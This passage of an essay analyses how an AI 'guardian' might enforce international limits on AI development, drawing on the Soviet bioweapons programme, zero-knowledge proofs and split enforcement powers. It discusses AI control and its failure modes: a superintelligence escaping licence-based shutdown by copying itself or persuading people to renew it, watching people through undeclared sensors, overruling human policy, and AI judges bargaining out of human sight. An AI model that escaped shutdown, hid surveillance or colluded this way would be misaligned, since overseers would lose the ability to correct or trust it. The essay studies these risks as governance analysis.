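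The AI Futures Project still thinks a country would need more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive advantage. Its plan can tolerate the missing 1.5% because the declared projects are meant to achieve their goals before then. A guardian meant to prevent rivals for a century could not rely on that delay. The estimate is also uncertain, and *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

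Watching objects instead of people works only while a rival AI project needs a large physical footprint, and that footprint will shrink as computing needs fall.

Some AI research already leaves little for an inspector to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's draft would register. Testing the ideas at full scale takes many more chips, so the guardian might detect a project at that stage, but by then its builders would know how to proceed. If AI systems do the research, the guardian cannot look for the researchers either, because AI systems are easy to copy and smaller ones can run on ordinary computers.

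### A weapons programme in civilian laboratories

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical example of work that looked ordinary from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons, took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, and that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention.

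The expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Some belonged to the Ministry of Defence, but many belonged to the ministries of health and agriculture or to Biopreparat, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* calls an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical complex. Seven or eight plants were ready to start production if a major war seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tonnes of agent within a year. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that such plants are hard to inspect because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets.

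In October 1989 the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain. The following March, the British and American governments asked Moscow to end the programme, and between May 1990 and July 1991 they raised it with the Soviet leadership as many as 15 times. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the officials who ran it in their posts. Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories, then let the talks on access fail between 1993 and 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

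This programme was large, so it is an imperfect model for a few people with a few computers. Its buildings were hard to identify because each had a plausible civilian purpose. A future AI project might have the same advantage and also be tiny. A guardian watching only electricity, equipment sales and large buildings in 1980 would have seen a country with many microbiology institutes. It might have noticed that some of the institutes' scientists had stopped publishing, but only if it also watched people.

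The case also gives little reason to rely on informants. Suppose that 1,000 people understood the programme's purpose and that the director was the first to tell the West, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Each person's chance of reporting it in a given year would have been roughly one in 14,000. Rewards and asylum should raise that chance, but a state can lower it again by controlling its borders and punishing informants' families.

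Inspection would have been useful once inspectors knew which sites to visit. Western aid programmes later gave foreigners access to the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, and Leitenberg reports that this provided assurance that the work there had become legitimate. Inspection might also have protected a country falsely suspected of having a weapons programme. In the years before the treaty, American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false reports that the United States was secretly continuing a biological programme it had ended. Soviet spies apparently never found where the programme was supposed to be. Leitenberg does not think the deception influenced Soviet decisions, but without inspections the United States had no official way to show that the programme did not exist.

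### Reporting only a verdict

Searching ordinary laboratories would expose much lawful research. To limit the harm, the guardian could report only a verdict on each site, such as "complies" or "exceeds the training limit". If UNSCOM had worked that way, no government could have kept the recordings that its scanners made of Saddam's bodyguards.

Engineers are working on small versions of this. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read. It examines a company's private files there and answers questions about them, so no human inspector receives the files. When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong software, it correctly separated the compliant programs from the others. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) makes the general case for such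 tools. A tax auditor has to read a company's accounts to look for fraud, but a suitable program could search them and reveal only whether it had found signs of fraud.

The inspected state must then trust a verdict without seeing the evidence. If the guardian announces that a data centre broke the rules, its owner needs some way to tell a real violation from an error. If it announces compliance, rival states need to know that it inspected the data centre properly. The IAEA's inspectors can describe a broken seal or hand over half a sample, but a guardian that gives only a verdict provides no comparable evidence.

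Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. In such a proof, a prover convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The checker asks random questions that a prover with a false statement will often get wrong. If a false statement has a 50% chance of passing each round, its chance of passing 20 independent rounds is less than one in a million. The guardian could be the prover, and a much weaker computer owned by the accused state could be the checker.

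The usefulness of a zero-knowledge proof depends on the kind of statement being proved. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies claims that depend on outside data, such as a medical assessment that an AI system has drafted from an employee's confidential records. The checker is supposed to do far less work than the original calculation required and consult far less of the data. The paper reports that earlier research has found limits on such shortcuts even when privacy is not a requirement. A guardian's verdict would usually depend on outside data too, and a proof that the guardian applied the rule correctly would not establish that its sensor readings were genuine.

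*Agentic Witnessing* adds that such proofs cannot settle questions of meaning. They can establish that a program ran, but not that it amounts to forbidden research. The AI auditor in the sealed computer makes that judgement, so the finding depends on trusting the auditor and the maker of the seal rather than the proof. If the guardian designed both, the accused state would be relying on the guardian again.

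One way to reduce that reliance is to let each side use its own equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a design in which devices tap the traffic between chips, separate computers repeat the work, and the parties compare the results. The only parts that both sides must trust are analogue and simple enough to inspect. This design could support a verdict about how many operations a machine performed, but not a superintelligence's conclusion that a laboratory is six months from a dangerous discovery, which it might reach from a thousand small clues that no human could weigh.

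A sensible rule would allow penalties only for verdicts that somebody else can check. The guardian could use its unexplained suspicions to choose which buildings to visit, but not to punish their owners. It would then sometimes be right about a project but unable to act until it found better evidence, which is a real drawback because it may have little time.

### What else the guardian is watching

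An acknowledged guardian could publish its own declaration, listing every sensor, data feed and inspection it uses. If the list covered chip factories, the electricity grid and 3,000 data centres, human auditors could visit the listed sensors and confirm that each does what the list says, but they could not confirm that the guardian has no others. This is the problem of the eleventh data centre with the roles reversed, and it is harder because the guardian is stronger than the people inspecting it.

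Audits would provide little reassurance. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the guardian watches people secretly, and that human auditors would miss it 99% of the time. A clean audit should lower the observer's estimate only to 49.7%. UNSCOM reportedly missed antennas that human technicians had hidden in its own camera system, and a superintelligence could presumably hide its surveillance better.

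Daley proposes that the inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He limits this to information that passes through the agreed channels, because such safeguards cannot control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. They also could not control a guardian's undeclared watching, which by definition would happen outside those channels.

Auditors might do better to measure how much data the guardian can receive than to search for its sensors. If the guardian had to run in known data centres, engineers could limit the data that entered them. Suppose the limit is 10 gigabits a second and a compressed video stream uses one megabit a second. The guardian could then receive at most 10,000 camera feeds at once, far too few to film everybody. But a phone or camera could analyse what it records and send only a short summary. A daily note of 1,000 characters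 on each of 8 billion people would use less than 0.8 gigabits a second, well within the limit. So a cap on data would stop the guardian from watching everyone by video but not from receiving summaries about everyone, which might be more useful to it.

Close inspection also creates new risks. Oversight requires access, which gives the overseer a chance to misuse what it sees. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* calls this the recursive oversight problem. A committee that could read all the guardian's records would hold the military and commercial secrets of every inspected state, so governments would have strong reasons to bribe or infiltrate it. If the committee received only verdicts, it would have to trust whatever produced them.

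Plan A would watch AI systems more thoroughly than any of the other proposals. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor every action, people would investigate anything suspicious, and connections to the data centres would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The monitored systems would be about as capable as the most brilliant people. *Introducing Plan A* states that none of these mechanisms would control a true superintelligence.

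### Splitting the guardian's powers

If nobody can see everything the guardian does, its designers could at least avoid giving it every power. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. One AI system might collect evidence, another might judge it, and governments or a third system might carry out any penalty.

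The IAEA has benefited from a separation between those who supply intelligence and those who judge it. Hibbs recalls that in 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. The governments that supplied the intelligence did not control his judgement. A single guardian that gathered its own tips and ruled on them would have no independent judge of those tips.

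The number of approvals required for an attack matters. Suppose three independent judges each have a 10% chance of approving an unjustified attack and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of unjustified attacks go ahead, but about 27% of justified ones are blocked. If two votes are enough, both figures are 2.8%. A two-thirds rule therefore seems better than unanimity, which would also bring back the vetoes that protected North Korea.

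These figures depend heavily on the judges being independent. If the three judges were trained by similar methods and had a 5% chance of sharing a flaw, adding more judges of the same kind could not bring the risk below 5%. Superintelligent judges might also reach private agreements. In one stage of the Plan A scenario, AI systems with different values settle their conflicts through bargaining that people cannot understand. Such bargaining might keep the peace, but it would give people little reason to rely on the systems to restrain one another.

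Expiry dates would limit how long a mistake could last. Goertzel's Nanny would hand over power within 200 years, but a guardian's powers could lapse every ten years unless governments voted to renew them. A few governments might then end the protection by blocking renewal, and a patient builder could prepare chips and plans for that date. If the powers instead continued without a vote, the expiry date would mean little.

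The regime would also need a way to make an expired guardian stop. Koopmanschap and Barten's catalogue includes chips that need a periodic licence to keep working. Several governments could hold the licence keys for the guardian's own chips. A superintelligence might copy itself elsewhere or persuade somebody to renew the licence, so this would not restrain a guardian determined to stay. It would mainly help with a guardian that was still faithful but had outdated rules. It might also make a refusal to stop easier to recognise, since the guardian would have to evade the licence requirement.

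### Whether a safe guardian is easier to build

All these remedies are weakest against a guardian that tries to escape them, which is why Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection matters so much. If a safe Nanny is nearly as hard to build as any safe superintelligence, a guardian cannot give people more time to solve the safety problems, because they would have to solve them before switching it on.

A reader commenting on *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* credits Goertzel with the plausible reply that building a Nanny would probably take less understanding than building a fully friendly AI that keeps its goals while rewriting itself. But the reader agrees with Anissimov in rejecting Goertzel's certainty that he could design a Nanny that worked.

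A guardian that ran a declared inspection regime might be easier still in some respects. It would need to count chips, compare records and impose only a fixed set of penalties, without having to know what makes a good life or how to govern an economy. But it would also need to recognise a dangerous AI of a kind nobody had seen before, interpret its own limits honestly even when breaking them would make its task easier, and refrain from improving itself in order to inspect better. These are close to the central problems of making any superintelligence safe. I think the narrower task makes the guardian's rules easier to write, but helps much less with ensuring that it follows them.

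Designers could also give the job to something weaker than a superintelligence. In the Plan A scenario, people spend about ten years using closely controlled AI systems, roughly as capable as the best humans, to study how to make AI trustworthy. Around 2040, before anyone has built a superintelligence, they give systems they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. *Introducing Plan A* treats proving a superintelligence safe as harder than proving these systems safe. Such an inspector would lose a direct conflict with a rival superintelligence, but to prevent one from being built, it might only need to be faster and more numerous than the builders. It would also be easier for people to audit. The plan still depends on solving the problem for the weaker systems, so it reduces the difficulty Muehlhauser and Salamon raise but doesn't remove it.

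A safe guardian would be worth having even if it were as hard to build as any other safe superintelligence, because the first group's success in building one would not stop a careless group from building something dangerous a year later. This argument supports creating a guardian after the hardest work is done, whereas Goertzel wanted one to provide time for that work.

### Consent and appeal

A state can join most arms control agreements after weighing the drawbacks of inspection, and can later leave. Iraq in 1991 had no such choice. If a guardian would inspect every country whether or not it agreed, a country's signature would be weak evidence of consent, but states could still consent to the details, such as how many visits to accept and which penalties to allow.

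Those details are partly political. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could describe how often an earthquake resembled an explosion, but each number was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. A superintelligence could calculate the chance of missing a rival AI project at each level of inspection far better than anyone in 1963 could calculate the chance of missing a nuclear test. But it would have no special authority to decide how much privacy people should give up to lower that chance from 2% to 1%.

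Plan A tries to divide these roles. Its trusted AI systems control what *Introducing Plan A* calls the "sovereignty layer", while people continue to run the "policy layer". The systems could therefore refuse to launch nuclear missiles for a leader attempting a coup. In an inspection regime divided this way, governments would set the limits on chips and visits, and the guardian would enforce them. It would be difficult to decide who settles disputes about the boundary between the two layers. A guardian that may overrule any policy it considers too dangerous could eventually treat most inspection rules as questions of safety.

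An appeal court could settle such disputes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve search warrants. This would give the host some protection without letting it veto a particular search. To avoid delay, the guardian could switch off suspicious machines before a hearing, but it would need a ruling before destroying them because only a shutdown can be reversed if it proves mistaken.

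Like any human auditor, the court would have trouble judging evidence gathered by a cleverer party. It could ask for evidence it could check independently and reject a case that rested only on the guardian's reputation. A court that found for the guardian every time would not reassure anybody, even though the guardian might simply have been right every time. The court's authority would become clear the first time it ordered the guardian to withdraw from a building the guardian still considered dangerous.

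Appeals would also have to be open to individuals and companies, not only governments. A state might consent to interviews with its researchers to get better trade terms, or agree to the closure of a company that the ruling party disliked, without the consent of the researchers or the company. The 1972 nuclear agreements let states take disputes to arbitration but gave no such right to the people who worked in the plants. This mattered little when inspectors mostly weighed drums of uranium, but a guardian that has to look for small projects among millions of people would need to give each of those people a way to complain.
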